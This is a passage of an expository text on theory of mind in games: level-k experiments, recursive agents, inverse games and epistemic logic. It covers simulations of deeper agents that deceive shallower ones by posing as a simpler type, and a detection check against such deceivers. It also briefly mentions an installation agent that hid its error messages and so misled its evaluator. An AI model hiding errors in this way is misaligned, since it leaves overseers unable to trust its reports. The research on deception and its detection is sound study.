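Camerer and colleagues concede that plain level-k theory fits the data about as well overall as their own model. They object to it because it makes implausible predictions, such as the flip-flopping firms, and because its players' expectations become less accurate the deeper they think.

### How deep people go

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports an experiment in which groups of 15 to 18 people played four rounds for a prize of 20 marks (about $13) per round. The 67 people who played the two-thirds version guessed 36.7 on average in the first round. Nobody guessed 0, and one in ten guessed above 67. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33.3 (step one) or 22.2 (step two), with few in between, and no more than a tenth were at step three or beyond. The best guess would have been about 25, so people at step two did well, and anyone who played the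 equilibrium of 0 would have lost.

Other groups played with a different multiplier. When the target was half the average, guesses clustered around 25 and 12.5, and when it was four-thirds of the average, most people guessed above 50. These shifts are good evidence that many people start from 50 and apply the multiplier once or twice. Starting from 100 and ruling out numbers too high to win can't explain where the guesses cluster in the four-thirds game, because no guess in that game is too high to win.

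Camerer and colleagues fitted $\tau$ to 24 sets of guesses from such games. The estimates have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, but they vary widely between groups:

| Players (two-thirds of the average) | Number of people | Average guess | Estimated $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
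| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper readers who sent in a guess | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

The last column mostly restates the column before it in different units, because the researchers chose each $\tau$ to match the average guess. The spread of the guesses is a better test, because they did not choose $\tau$ to match it. Across the 24 data sets, the predicted and actual spreads correlated at 0.72.

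Depth also varies with the game. In 60 estimates from other kinds of game, the median $\tau$ was 1.55 and the middle half lay between 0.98 and 2.21. It was about 0.7 in market entry games and about 1.9 in one set of games with small payoff tables. Estimates were below 1 in unpublished data on games where a player has to work out what another player's move reveals. Asking people what they expected others to do sometimes made them think a step further. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled $\tau$ in one guessing game, although only 14 people played for the higher amount. Camerer and colleagues suggest that people weigh the benefit of another step against the effort, which would explain why trained players and people playing for higher stakes tend to think more steps ahead. They leave a model of this to future work.

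The average of 1.5 steps is not settled either. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) cites a later estimate closer to 0.5. Only players at level 2 or above credit others with expectations, so whether beliefs about beliefs are common or fairly rare in these games depends on which estimate is right.

### A level is not a line of thought

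Someone who guesses 22 may have thought, "They will assume that everyone else guesses at random." But in the cognitive hierarchy, players at level 5 and level 50 name almost the same number. A game theorist who has worked out the equilibrium but doubts that the others have could also guess about 22, as could someone with no theory about the others who remembers that the average last time was about 34. The guess shows roughly what average the player expects, but many different thoughts could lead to that expectation.

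High guesses are ambiguous too. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so naming 0 is safe whatever the opponent thinks. Yet 24 community college students averaged 54 in this version. They probably just hadn't seen how the game works, since they didn't need a deeper model of their opponent to do better.

Repetition brings a similar problem, because guesses can fall from round to round even if people aren't learning to think further ahead. In Nagel's two-thirds groups, the median guess fell from around 30 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. But when steps are counted from the previous round's average instead of from 50, step two remained the most common choice in rounds two to four, though the share of players at step three rose from 12% to 25%. Nagel found that a simple rule that doesn't involve beliefs explained most of the changes: people whose last guess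 was too high, relative to the average they started from, cut further next time, and people whose guess was too low cut less. The rule predicted the direction of the change 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the assumption that everyone always cuts further.

In three of the payoff-table games, people often chose the equilibrium action, even though no number of reasoning steps leads to it. The cognitive hierarchy model fit these games best with $\tau$ set to 0, which means that everyone chose at random.

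Evidence about how people think helps more than further choices would in testing whether they reason in steps. Nagel's players wrote comments on their guesses, and these seemed to support the step model. De Weerd and colleagues add that the cognitive hierarchy model agrees with what people report, how long they take and where they look. Some people therefore probably reason in steps, but one guess is still not enough to identify a particular person's level.

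### When another level pays

Simulations avoid this difficulty, because the designer knows how each agent reasons and can measure what the reasoning earns.

Vidal and Durfee, in *The Impact of Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, built a market with five buyers and eight sellers. For each sale, the sellers name their prices and the buyer picks one, then finds out how good the product is. Better products cost more to make. They ran each mix of agents 100 times, with 10,000 sales per run. In their numbering, a 1-level agent predicts others only from past behaviour, and a 2-level agent models how others decide.

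When all the other agents were 0-level and every seller offered the same quality, a 1-level seller gained nothing, because the price soon settled and left nothing to predict. When quality varied, the price kept changing, and the more often it changed, the more sales the 1-level seller won. In a fuller account, Vidal and Durfee explain that a 0-level seller learns only from the profit on its own bids, while a 1-level seller can learn from every bid its rivals make. The 1-level seller can therefore keep up in a fast market, while the 0-level seller has time to learn what it needs only in a slow one.

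The same ability could also reduce a seller's earnings when the buyers were 1-level too. These buyers remembered the quality that each seller had delivered, but the 1-level seller treated them as 0-level and charged too much, so it earned less than a 0-level seller with identical products. The advantage also shrank as the number of 1-level sellers grew. Once there were more than four, a 0-level seller with the same product earned more than they did.

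A 2-level seller won the vast majority of sales against 1-level rivals, even when some of them offered slightly better products. However, Vidal and Durfee had given it perfect models of everyone else. The result shows how much a seller can gain from a correct deeper model. An agent that had to learn the model could gain much less, and an incorrect model can lead to mistakes like the overcharging seller's.

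De Weerd and colleagues tested deeper agents in four competitive games, starting with rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can beat a random player on average, so modelling the opponent helps only if the opponent follows a pattern. If both players have been playing rock, a zero-order agent expects more rock and plays paper. A first-order agent expects its opponent to reason this way, so it plays scissors. A second-order agent expects scissors and plays rock. A third-order agent expects rock and plays paper, like the zero-order agent, because the game has only three moves.

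Each agent played 20 games in a row against an opponent one order lower, and the researchers averaged 500 such matches for every combination of learning speeds. First-order agents beat zero-order ones unless they learned very slowly. Second-order agents beat first-order ones by a slightly smaller margin. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order ones. When fourth-order agents met third-order ones, the faster learner won.

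The third-order agent's advantage remained small in a version with five moves, each of which still loses to exactly one other, so the shortage of moves was not the main reason for it. The pattern also held in Limited Bidding, in which each player has five tokens worth 1 to 5 and bids one per round. On a scale from −1 to 1, the second-order agent scored on average 0.13 lower there than the first-order agent when each played an opponent one order below it. The third-order agent scored above 0.1 only against an opponent that did not learn.

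De Weerd and colleagues attribute this to the opponent's confusion. The third-order agent has a better model of its opponent's reasoning, but the opponent keeps changing how it reasons. Agents start with zero-order play and move up as their predictions succeed. When a third-order agent reaches second-order play, all its second-order opponent's predictions fail, so the opponent loses confidence in them and drops back to zero-order play. If the third-order agent drops down to exploit this, the opponent's predictions start working again and it moves back up.

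Modelling an opponent also requires the opponent to be predictable. In rock–paper–scissors–lizard–Spock, each move loses to two others, so an opponent who wants to beat paper could play either scissors or lizard. In an earlier study, *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij found that the first-order agent's best score against a zero-order opponent fell from 0.9 in the ordinary game to 0.3 in this one. In simple games, a longer memory of the opponent's moves seemed to help more than theory of mind. Theory of mind offered a benefit beyond that of memory only in games as complex as Limited Bidding.

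#### A negotiation on a changing board

In 2022, de Weerd and colleagues directly studied when memory fails, using *Colored Trails*, a negotiation game on a board of 25 coloured tiles. Each player has four coloured chips and a goal, and must hand in a chip of the matching colour to step onto a tile. A player earns 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for each tile short of it, and earns 5 for each unused chip. Two bidders simultaneously offer to swap chips with a third player, the responder, who accepts the better offer or neither. All three can see everyone's chips and goals, so nobody holds a false belief about the board. The bidders only have to predict each other and the responder.

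A zero-order bidder records which offers responders have accepted in the same situation. A first-order bidder also puts itself in the other players' positions and works out what they would do. After 1,000 practice games, the researchers measured how much one more game improved each player's score and averaged the results over 5,000 runs.

On a board that never changed, zero-order bidders gained 14.8 points against a zero-order rival, and first-order bidders gained 16.8. With a new board every game, the zero-order bidders gained nothing and the first-order bidders gained 22.0. There are $5^{25}$ possible boards, so the record almost never contained the current one. Without a record of the current board, the zero-order bidder assumed that the responder would accept anything, so it asked for all the chips.

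Like the neighbour's log of homecomings, the record works well only until the situation changes. But the 22-point gap also reflects how crude this record is. A learner that could carry a lesson such as "responders refuse offers that leave them with nothing" from one board to the next would surely gain more than zero, without attributing any goals to the responders.

Second-order bidders did better than first-order ones, but only if their rival also used theory of mind. Third-order bidders did slightly better still, and a fourth order added nothing. Much of the benefit went to the responder. On the fixed board, two zero-order bidders gained about 15.0 points each and the responder gained 21.4. Two second-order bidders gained only 14.4 each, while the responder gained 28.1, because each bidder foresaw a generous offer from the other and had to match it. An extra level can therefore help each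 bidder, given what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither had it.

### Everyone one step ahead

In plain level-k theory, every player believes that all the others are exactly one level below them, so for any two players, at least one is wrong about the other. If Ann is at level 3 and Bob is at level 2, Ann is right about Bob, but Bob thinks Ann is at level 1. If both are at level 2, each underestimates the other. If all the players were at level 2, each would expect an average of 33.3 and name 22.2, and the winning number would be 14.8.

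Camerer and colleagues defend a version of this assumption on psychological grounds. People are often overconfident about their relative skill, and someone who can't follow a fourth step of reasoning may not notice that others can. They also tested a model in which players recognise that others think as deeply as they do. This model fitted five data sets worse and brought back some of the circularity that the levels were meant to remove, since everyone at a given level then has to predict players who are predicting them.

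Their own remedy is the distribution over levels, which corrects the belief that all other players are at the same level. It makes deep thinkers' beliefs nearly accurate, because at $\tau$ = 1.5 fewer than 2% of players are above level 4. It helps a level-1 player much less, because that player still expects everyone else to guess at random. The I-POMDP allows a similar mixture of lower levels, but it too leaves out agents at the modeller's own level.

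A fixed distribution describes a crowd of strangers. Against a single opponent, it makes more sense to learn the opponent's level from experience. De Weerd and colleagues' agents do this by attaching a confidence $c_k$ between 0 and 1 to each order $k$ of theory of mind. In the competitive games, they update it after every round with a learning speed $\lambda$:

$$c_k \leftarrow \begin{cases} (1-\lambda)\,c_k & \text{if order } k \text{ predicted wrongly} \\ c_k & \text{if order } k \text{ and some lower order } (\geq 1) \text{ were both right} \\ (1-\lambda)\,c_k + \lambda & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

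With $\lambda$ = 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 rises to 0.96 after a correct prediction and falls to 0.36 after a wrong one. The middle line keeps the agent from attributing more depth to its opponent than is needed to explain the opponent's moves. An agent capable of second-order reasoning can thus play as a first-order agent against a simple opponent. But it still can't represent an opponent that reasons as deeply as it does, and against one, all its predictions may fail, as they did for the confused second-order agent.

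Errors in the level-0 model are a separate problem, because every level builds on the one below. If level-0 players really average 30 instead of 50, the level-2 guess should be 13.3 instead of 22.2, even if the reasoning in between is sound. *A new multi-level Theory of Mind model for strategic decision-making scenarios* (Manenti, Khoneiveh and Gläscher, 2025) therefore replaces the fixed level-0 rule with a learned mixture of rules, such as "repeat your last move", "copy the opponent's last move" and "stay after a win, switch after a loss". Each rule gains weight when it predicts the opponent's move, and older evidence gradually counts for less. Higher levels then best-respond to the resulting forecast.

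They tested this on simulated games of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. From 1,000 sequences of moves, the model reliably distinguished level-1 agents from level-2 agents. The test was easy, since the researchers had generated the sequences with the same model and gave it the true parameter values. Even so, the model could not distinguish all the level-0 rules from one another. In matching pennies, "stay after a win, switch after a loss" always produces the same moves as another rule on the list, "do the opposite of the opponent's last move".

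When zero-order agents are flexible, it is also harder to tell from an agent's behaviour how deeply it reasons. De Weerd and colleagues' zero-order bidders can learn from the offers of more sophisticated rivals, and may eventually make offers that suit the responder's goal without representing that the responder has a goal.

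## When one agent models more deeply than the other

An agent that reasons in levels can represent only agents at lower levels than its own, because representing agents at its own level would put it one level higher. Adding levels raises this limit but doesn't remove it, so every such agent has possible opponents that it can't represent.

An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule cannot tell from the update alone that it has met an opponent deeper than any it models. The rule divides probability among the hypotheses the agent already has, and the probabilities add up to one even if every hypothesis is wrong. The agent therefore settles on whichever shallower type best fits what it has seen. A deeper opponent can predict which type that will be, and can act so that the agent mistakes it for a type it treats well.

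### Posing as a simpler type

Nitay Alon, Peter Dayan and their co-authors have simulated this in several games. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023), Alon, Schulz and colleagues began with a seller who learns a buyer's preferences from the buyer's choices. Buyers who modelled the seller's inference distorted their choices to hide their preferences. Sellers who modelled these buyers became sceptical and learned to reinterpret or ignore the choices.

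In the AIhub interview *AI and Theory of Mind* (2026), Alon traces the idea to an evening with his four-year-old son. Alon asked whether the boy wanted to watch television or hear a bedtime story. The boy guessed that his father would later threaten to take away whichever one he chose as his favourite, so he said he disliked television and liked bedtime stories best.

A repeated ultimatum game shows the steps in more detail. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) had a sender and a receiver play it for 12 rounds. In each round, the sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share. They split the money that way if the receiver accepts, and both get nothing if it refuses. The players' depths follow the depth-of-mentalising scale, which starts at −1 for agents that only react.

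| Depth | Player | How it plays |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Random sender | Makes every offer equally often, whatever the receiver does |
| −1 | Threshold sender | Opens with nothing, offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance, and always keeps at least its threshold (0.1 or 0.5) |
| 0 | Receiver | Infers which of these senders it faces |
| 1 | Sender | Models the depth-0 receiver's inference |
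| 2 | Receiver | Models the depth-1 sender |

A depth-0 receiver does well against the simple senders. If it faces a threshold sender, it refuses low offers until they rise. If it faces a random sender, refusing achieves nothing, so it accepts any offer that meets its minimum.

The receiver can usually identify its sender from the first offer. In this simulation, a threshold sender is about 22,000 times as likely to offer nothing first as to offer 0.1. A random sender choosing in steps of 0.1 offers 0.1 one time in eleven. So if a receiver starts with equal odds on the three possible senders and the first offer is 0.1, it will be about 99.9% sure that its sender is random.

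The depth-1 sender exploits this. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which convinces the receiver that the sender is random, and then drops to the lowest offer the receiver will take. The low offers that follow don't make the receiver suspicious, because a random sender is exactly as likely to offer 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as any other four amounts. In a similar version by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (*ℵ-IPOMDP*, 2026), the deceptive sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's threshold.

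One definition of deception has four conditions. The deception must benefit the deceiver, make a false type look at least as likely as the true one, and lead the victim to act against its own interests. The deceiver must also model more deeply than the victim. This last condition makes the definition narrower than ordinary usage, because it excludes cases like the installation agent that hid its error messages, which misled its evaluator without modelling anyone.

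A depth-2 receiver has the depth-1 sender among its hypotheses, so it recognises the sender's trick and can deceive the sender in turn. A receiver that would accept any offer refuses low ones, and the sender mistakes it for one that insists on at least 0.35. This pushes a sender with a threshold of 0.5 to offer more. The sender's advantage shrinks, but it still has the stronger position because it never has to offer more than 0.4.

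### Too deep for the opponent

*Over-mentalising* is attributing more complex reasoning to another person than that person is doing. Alon and colleagues give the example of waving to a friend across the street who doesn't wave back. The friend may not have seen you, but you could conclude that the friend saw you and chose to ignore you, or even followed you there to upset you by pretending not to see you.

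Their depth-2 receiver makes this mistake because it assumes that any sender with a strategy is at depth 1. It knows that a depth-1 sender may pose as a random one, so it needs more evidence to accept that a sender really is random. It took five rounds on average to accept this, compared with two for the depth-0 receiver.

The receiver made a worse mistake against a threshold sender. The threshold sender opens by offering nothing, which a depth-1 sender wouldn't do. The receiver has no hypothesis that covers threshold senders, so it concludes that this one is random and accepts most of its offers. The offers stay low because the sender raises them only after a refusal. Because the receiver rarely refuses, it never sees the sender respond to a refusal, which would correct its belief. A depth-0 receiver would have refused the same offers and earned more.

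Alon and colleagues propose over-mentalising as a possible cause of paranoia, but so far the evidence is from simulations, and they suggest experiments with people to test the idea. The slow recognition of random senders resembles excessive suspicion. The larger loss resembles it less, because it comes from treating a sender that responds to refusals as one that doesn't. Suspicion also depended on how predictable the players were. When the researchers made all the players much more erratic, the depth-2 receiver mistook a random sender for a clumsy depth-1 sender with a low threshold, and no longer suspected a trick.

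The larger loss also depends on the assumption that an opponent is exactly one level down. A receiver that considered every lower level, as agents in the I-POMDP and the cognitive hierarchy can, would keep threshold senders among its hypotheses and could learn to refuse their offers. Alon and colleagues suggest this remedy and note that it takes more computation. Such a receiver would probably still be slow to accept that a sender is random, since a deceiver could have made the same offers. Exploitation by a deeper opponent is a more general problem, because a receiver that considers every lower level still doesn't consider the higher ones.

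### Noticing that no model fits

The 2026 paper proposes a defence that doesn't require more depth. An agent may be unable to represent its opponent and still notice that none of the opponents it can represent would behave like this. Alon and colleagues add such a check to an I-POMDP agent and call the result the ℵ-IPOMDP, after the Hebrew letter aleph. After every round, the agent does the following:

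1. For each type it can model, it simulates many ways the game might have gone against that type, taking its own moves into account.
2. It checks whether the opponent's actions form a typical pattern for the type. To do this, it compresses the observed sequence with gzip, a file-compression program that shrinks repetitive data more than varied data. It then compares the result with those for 200 simulated sequences.
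3. It checks whether its own total reward so far is typical of the simulated totals.
4. If a type fails either check, the agent rules it out for the rest of the game.
5. If at least one type remains, the agent plays as it normally would. If none remains, it switches to a fallback policy.

When an opponent's actions don't depend on earlier ones, the agent can replace the compression test with a simpler comparison. It checks that the observed frequency of each action, $F_h(a)$, is close to the frequency $F_\theta(a)$ predicted for type $\theta$:

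$$|F_h(a) - F_\theta(a)| \le \delta\, F_\theta(a)$$

In the compression test, $\delta$ instead sets the percentiles between which a result counts as typical. A second parameter, $\omega$, does the same for the reward. At $\omega$ = 0.1, for example, the total reward must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated totals.

These checks can expose the false random sender even though Bayes' rule can't. An opening offer of 0.3 followed by eleven offers of 0.1 is as likely to come from a random sender as any other particular sequence, but it adds up to only 1.4. Random offers over 12 rounds add up to 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so this total is more than four standard deviations too low, which is very strong evidence against a random sender. The long run of identical offers also compresses unusually well.

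The receiver's fallback in the ultimatum game is to refuse every further offer, which leaves both players with nothing for the rest of the game. The deeper sender can simulate the receiver, so it can foresee these refusals and has a reason to avoid triggering them.

#### Results and false alarms

The deceptive sender still posed as random, but it now had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's total from falling too low. At $\delta$ = 0.1 and $\omega$ = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Eventually the sender could no longer profit from acceptable offers and triggered the fallback.

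A smaller gap didn't always mean the receiver earned more. Alon and colleagues use 0.1 per round as the benchmark for what an exploited receiver earns. Against the sender with a threshold of 0.1, the receiver earned 0.2 under the best settings. The sender with a threshold of 0.5 triggered the fallback quickly, and the receiver earned less than 0.1 unless $\delta$ and $\omega$ were both 0.1. In those games, the main effect was to reduce what the sender gained from deception.

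False alarms were common. Even at $\omega$ = 0.1, the reward check accepts only the middle 80% of totals, so a random sender has about a 20% chance of failing it in any round. The agent never reconsiders a type it has ruled out, so the risk grows with each round. With both parameters at 0.1, the probability of a false alarm stayed below one half, but at strict settings it rose to almost 1. Even low settings reduced the receiver's average reward against a random sender from 0.5 to about 0.4. That loss is about as large as the best gain against the low-threshold deceiver, so the defence makes sense only where deceivers are fairly common or where deterring them has further value.

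The check can also fail for reasons unrelated to depth. Alon and colleagues assume that the agent is right about everything except how deeply its opponent reasons. If the agent is wrong about the opponent's payoffs, or if the opponent makes mistakes, the agent may start refusing a harmless opponent's offers. It can even react this way to a partner who is more generous than expected. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, which could make the response less drastic.

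A careful deceiver can stay within the limits and take a smaller profit. The agent learns nothing about what such a deceiver wants. No single parameter setting worked best against every sender.

### Being wrong about what others believe about you

In another game from the same paper, a row player chooses top or bottom while a column player chooses left, middle or right. The computer first picks one of two payoff tables at random. In the cases below, only the row player knows which one. Each entry in the table is the amount the row player wins from the column player in a round. The game has 12 rounds, and the players learn their winnings only at the end.

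| Payoff table | Row player's choice | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the computer has picked table 1. A depth −1 row player assumes that the columns are equally likely, so it prefers top, which is worth 2 points on average, to bottom, which is worth about 0.67. A depth-0 column player who sees "top" infers table 1, picks the middle column and loses nothing. A depth-1 row player therefore plays bottom, as a depth −1 player would in table 2. The column player wrongly infers table 2, picks left and loses 4 points. Against a depth-0 opponent, the depth-1 row player finished about 7 points ahead on average, close to the maximum of 8.

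A depth-2 column player expects the bluff. When it sees "bottom", it infers that they are playing table 1 and picks "right", which wins it 2 points a round. The row player knows the table and the column player's payoffs, but it is wrong about what the column player believes about it. It thinks its bluff is working and attributes the unexpected choices to chance. With the ℵ check, the row player notices that the column player's choices don't fit a depth-0 opponent and switches to the row with the better worst case, which is "top" in table 1. The column player then does best to pick "middle", and neither player gains anything.

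Two agents can also misjudge each other in this way when they reason equally deeply. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, simulate two cars on a road with two lanes, each 2 metres wide. Both cars aim to drive in the middle of the same lane, 1 metre from the road's edge. Car 1 is already there, while car 2 starts beside it in the other lane, 3.2 metres from the same edge. They must stay at least 2 metres apart.

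Each car has a goal and an estimate of the other car's goal. It finds an equilibrium of the game it thinks they are playing, then follows its own part of that equilibrium. This calculation assumes that both cars know both goals. A car can therefore be wrong about the other car's goal, and also about what the other car thinks the first car's goal is.

Khan and colleagues ran 64 simulations, varying each car's estimate of the other's target from 0.5 to 4 metres from the edge. When both estimates were correct, car 2 changed lanes safely. Moderate errors still allowed some lane changes, a few of them aggressive, and large errors often left the cars deadlocked. An observer who assumes that the cars know each other's goals could explain the deadlock by concluding that both want to stay in their lanes, but would then wrongly predict what they do next. The observer of the closed shop had a similar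 problem when it assumed that the shopper knew the shop was closed.

#### Inferring the misunderstanding

An *inverse game* is the problem of inferring what players want from how they play. Khan and colleagues call it level-1 inference when the observer estimates only goals, and level-2 inference when the observer also estimates what each agent thinks the others' goals are. These labels don't correspond to I-POMDP levels. Write $\hat{\Theta}^i$ for the observer's estimate of agent $i$'s goal and of $i$'s beliefs about the others' goals. If the observer sees the agents' actions with some noise, the best estimates minimise

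$$L(\hat{\Theta}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_t \big\| u^i_t(\hat{\Theta}^i) - y^i_t \big\|^2$$

Here $y^i_t$ is the action the observer saw agent $i$ take at time $t$, and $u^i_t(\hat{\Theta}^i)$ is the action $i$ would take in the game it thinks it is playing. Level-1 inference requires $\hat{\Theta}^i$ to be the same for every agent, which means they all agree about everyone's goals. Level-2 inference drops this requirement, so it can always fit the observed behaviour at least as well.

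For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Khan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error of level-1 inference. This limit shrinks to zero as the agents' estimates of one another become correct. In simulated three-step games of this kind, level-1 inference fitted the behaviour much worse as the agents' estimates diverged.

They also state a lower limit on this error, meant to show that it must grow with the disagreement. The proof doesn't establish this, because it fits one average game to all the agents, whereas the observer only has to match each agent's own actions. In a game with a single move, a set of wrong goals can often match those actions exactly. Inferring only the agents' goals is therefore risky when they misjudge one another, and an observer can't tell from a good fit to past behaviour whether they do.

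In the driving example, the observer received car positions with a typical error of 0.1 metres and began by estimating every target as 2 metres, the middle of the road. Both methods eventually found that the cars were aiming for 1 metre. Level-2 inference also estimated what each car believed about the other, but at first it wrongly attributed the deadlock to each car believing that the other wanted the middle of the road.

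Wrong explanations like this can persist because the loss $L$ isn't convex, or bowl-shaped. In one small example, two sets of estimates have losses of 0.06 and 0.60. If $L$ were convex, the loss halfway between them would be at most their average, 0.33, but it is 0.40. The method repeatedly adjusts its estimates to reduce the loss, so it can get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the lowest.

Once car 2 began to change lanes, the observer quickly worked out what car 2 believed about car 1's target. It also correctly inferred that car 1 thought car 2 preferred the other lane, but its estimate of the exact target car 1 attributed to car 2 never fully reached the true value. By then the cars had moved apart, and car 1's beliefs about car 2 no longer affected its driving.

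## Nested beliefs in logic

The observer of the two cars had to estimate each car's beliefs as a number of metres. Many questions about other minds, such as whether Anne knows that Sally saw her move the marble, need no numbers. *Epistemic logic*, the logic of knowledge and belief, is a way to state such questions exactly and answer them at any depth of nesting.

### Worlds and arrows

Logicians describe what someone believes by listing the situations that the person can't rule out. A model has three parts:

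- a set $W$ of *possible worlds*, each of which is one complete way that things might be;
- for each agent $a$, an *accessibility relation* $R_a$, where $w R_a v$ means that in world $w$, agent $a$ considers world $v$ possible;
- a valuation $V$, which gives the basic facts that hold in each world.

It helps to picture $w R_a v$ as an arrow from $w$ to $v$ with the agent's name on it. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds its arrows lead to:

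$$M, w \models B_a \varphi \iff M, v \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } v \text{ with } w R_a v$$

The left-hand side means "in world $w$ of model $M$, agent $a$ believes $\varphi$". Since $\varphi$ can be a statement about someone's beliefs, the same definition covers nested beliefs. To check whether Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, we start at the actual world, follow Anne's arrows, and then follow Sally's arrows from each world we reach. The statement is true if the marble is in the basket in every world we end up in.

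Different rules about the arrows give different kinds of attitude. The two standard systems are *S5* for knowledge and *KD45* for beliefs that may be false.

| Axiom | In words | Rule for the agent's arrows | S5 | KD45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | If you believe "if p then q" and you believe p, you believe q | None | Yes | Yes |
| T | What you know is true | Every world has an arrow to itself | Yes | No |
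| D | Your beliefs don't contradict each other | At least one arrow leaves every world | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | If you believe something, you believe that you believe it | Wherever two arrows in a row lead, a single arrow leads too | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | If you don't believe something, you believe that you don't | If arrows lead from one world to two others, those two have arrows to each other | Yes | Yes |

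S5 includes axiom T, under which whatever an agent knows is true, and KD45 does not. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call this axiom the main property by which philosophers distinguish knowledge from belief. In S5, the actual world is always among those an agent considers possible, but in KD45 it may not be, so the agent can have a false belief.

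Both systems idealise how people think. By axiom K, anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic also believes every theorem that follows from them, and axioms 4 and 5 give people perfect insight into their own beliefs. KD45 is still a useful check on other methods. For example, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mind the Perspective* that the perspectives their language-model system builds for each story character satisfy KD45.

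### Moving the marble

A model of this kind describes a single moment. *Dynamic epistemic logic* adds an *event model*, which lists the things that may have happened and has its own arrows. An arrow with Sally's name from event $e$ to event $f$ means that when $e$ happens, Sally thinks it may have been $f$. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to occur, and a postcondition, which gives the facts it changes.

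*Seeing is Believing* (Bolander, 2014) describes Anne's move with two events. In $e_0$, the marble goes from the basket to the box, and in $e_1$, nothing happens. The actual event is $e_0$. Anne's arrow leads from $e_0$ back to itself because she knows what she is doing. Sally's arrow leads from $e_0$ to $e_1$ because she is out of the room and doesn't know that anything has changed. At $e_1$, both have arrows back to $e_1$.

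The *product update* combines the old worlds with the events. If $Q_a$ stands for agent $a$'s arrows between events, the new worlds and arrows are

$$W' = \{(w,e) : M, w \models \mathrm{pre}(e)\}, \qquad (w,e)\,R'_a\,(v,f) \iff w R_a v \ \text{ and } \ e\,Q_a f$$

Each new world is a pair made up of an old world and an event that could have happened in it. An agent has an arrow from one pair to another only if it has arrows from the first old world to the second and from the first event to the second.

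Before the move there is one world $w$, with the marble in the basket, and both characters consider only $w$ possible. Neither event has a precondition, so the update produces two worlds: $u = (w, e_0)$, with the marble in the box, and $v = (w, e_1)$, with the marble still in the basket.

$$\text{Before:}\quad \overset{\text{Sally, Anne}}{\circlearrowright}\;\boxed{w:\ \text{basket}}$$

$$\text{After:}\quad \overset{\text{Anne}}{\circlearrowright}\;\boxed{u:\ \text{box}}\;\xrightarrow{\ \text{Sally}\ }\;\boxed{v:\ \text{basket}}\;\overset{\text{Sally, Anne}}{\circlearrowleft}$$

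The actual world is now $u$. Sally's only arrow from it leads to $v$, so she believes the marble is in the basket. Following Anne's arrow from $u$ leads back to $u$, and Sally's then leads to $v$, so Anne knows about Sally's mistake. Following Sally's arrow first and then Anne's also leads to $v$, so Sally thinks that Anne also believes the marble is in the basket. These two worlds are enough to work out their beliefs about each other's beliefs at any depth of nesting.

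#### Who can see whom

Bolander points out that this treatment fails if Sally never leaves the room. Anne's action is the same, so the event model should be the same, but Sally then ends up with a false belief about something that happened in front of her. This happens because the description of the move fixes who observes it, when that depends on the situation.

To fix this, Bolander adds basic facts such as "Sally sees Anne" to the worlds and makes the arrows between events conditional on them. Sally's arrow from $e_0$ leads back to $e_0$ if she sees Anne, and to $e_1$ if she doesn't. The same two events then cover any number of onlookers, whereas ordinary event models need $2^{n-1} + 1$ events for $n$ agents, or 513 for ten.

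Conditional arrows matter more in a second-order story. Suppose Sally leaves and then secretly watches through the window while Anne moves the marble. (Bolander works through the same plot with two other characters and a chocolate bar.) Just before the move, the actual world is one in which Sally is watching, but Anne considers possible only a world in which nobody is. After the update, three worlds matter:

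| World | Marble | Is Sally watching? | Sally's arrow leads to | Anne's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | Box | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Box | No | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Basket | No | 3 | 3 |

Sally's arrow from world 1 leads back to world 1, so she correctly believes that the marble is in the box. Anne thinks Sally will look in the basket, because Anne's arrow leads from world 1 to world 2, and Sally's leads from there to world 3, where the marble is in the basket. The same arrows give a third-order answer with no extra work: Sally knows that Anne is wrong about where she will look, because Sally's own arrow stays at world 1, and from there Anne's arrow and then Sally's lead to world 3.

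Bolander proves that no ordinary event model with two events can produce this result. The smallest one that can has three events, and its arrows already have the same pattern as the final table, so a person or program would have to solve the puzzle before writing the model down. With conditional arrows, they only have to record who acts and who starts or stops watching whom. Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, gave a humanoid robot a reasoning system based on this logic so that it could track first-order and higher-order beliefs.

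### Common knowledge

If everyone in a group knows $\varphi$, logicians write $E\varphi$. If everyone also knows that everyone knows it, they write $E^2\varphi$, and so on. A fact is *common knowledge* if all these statements are true:

$$C\varphi \equiv E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

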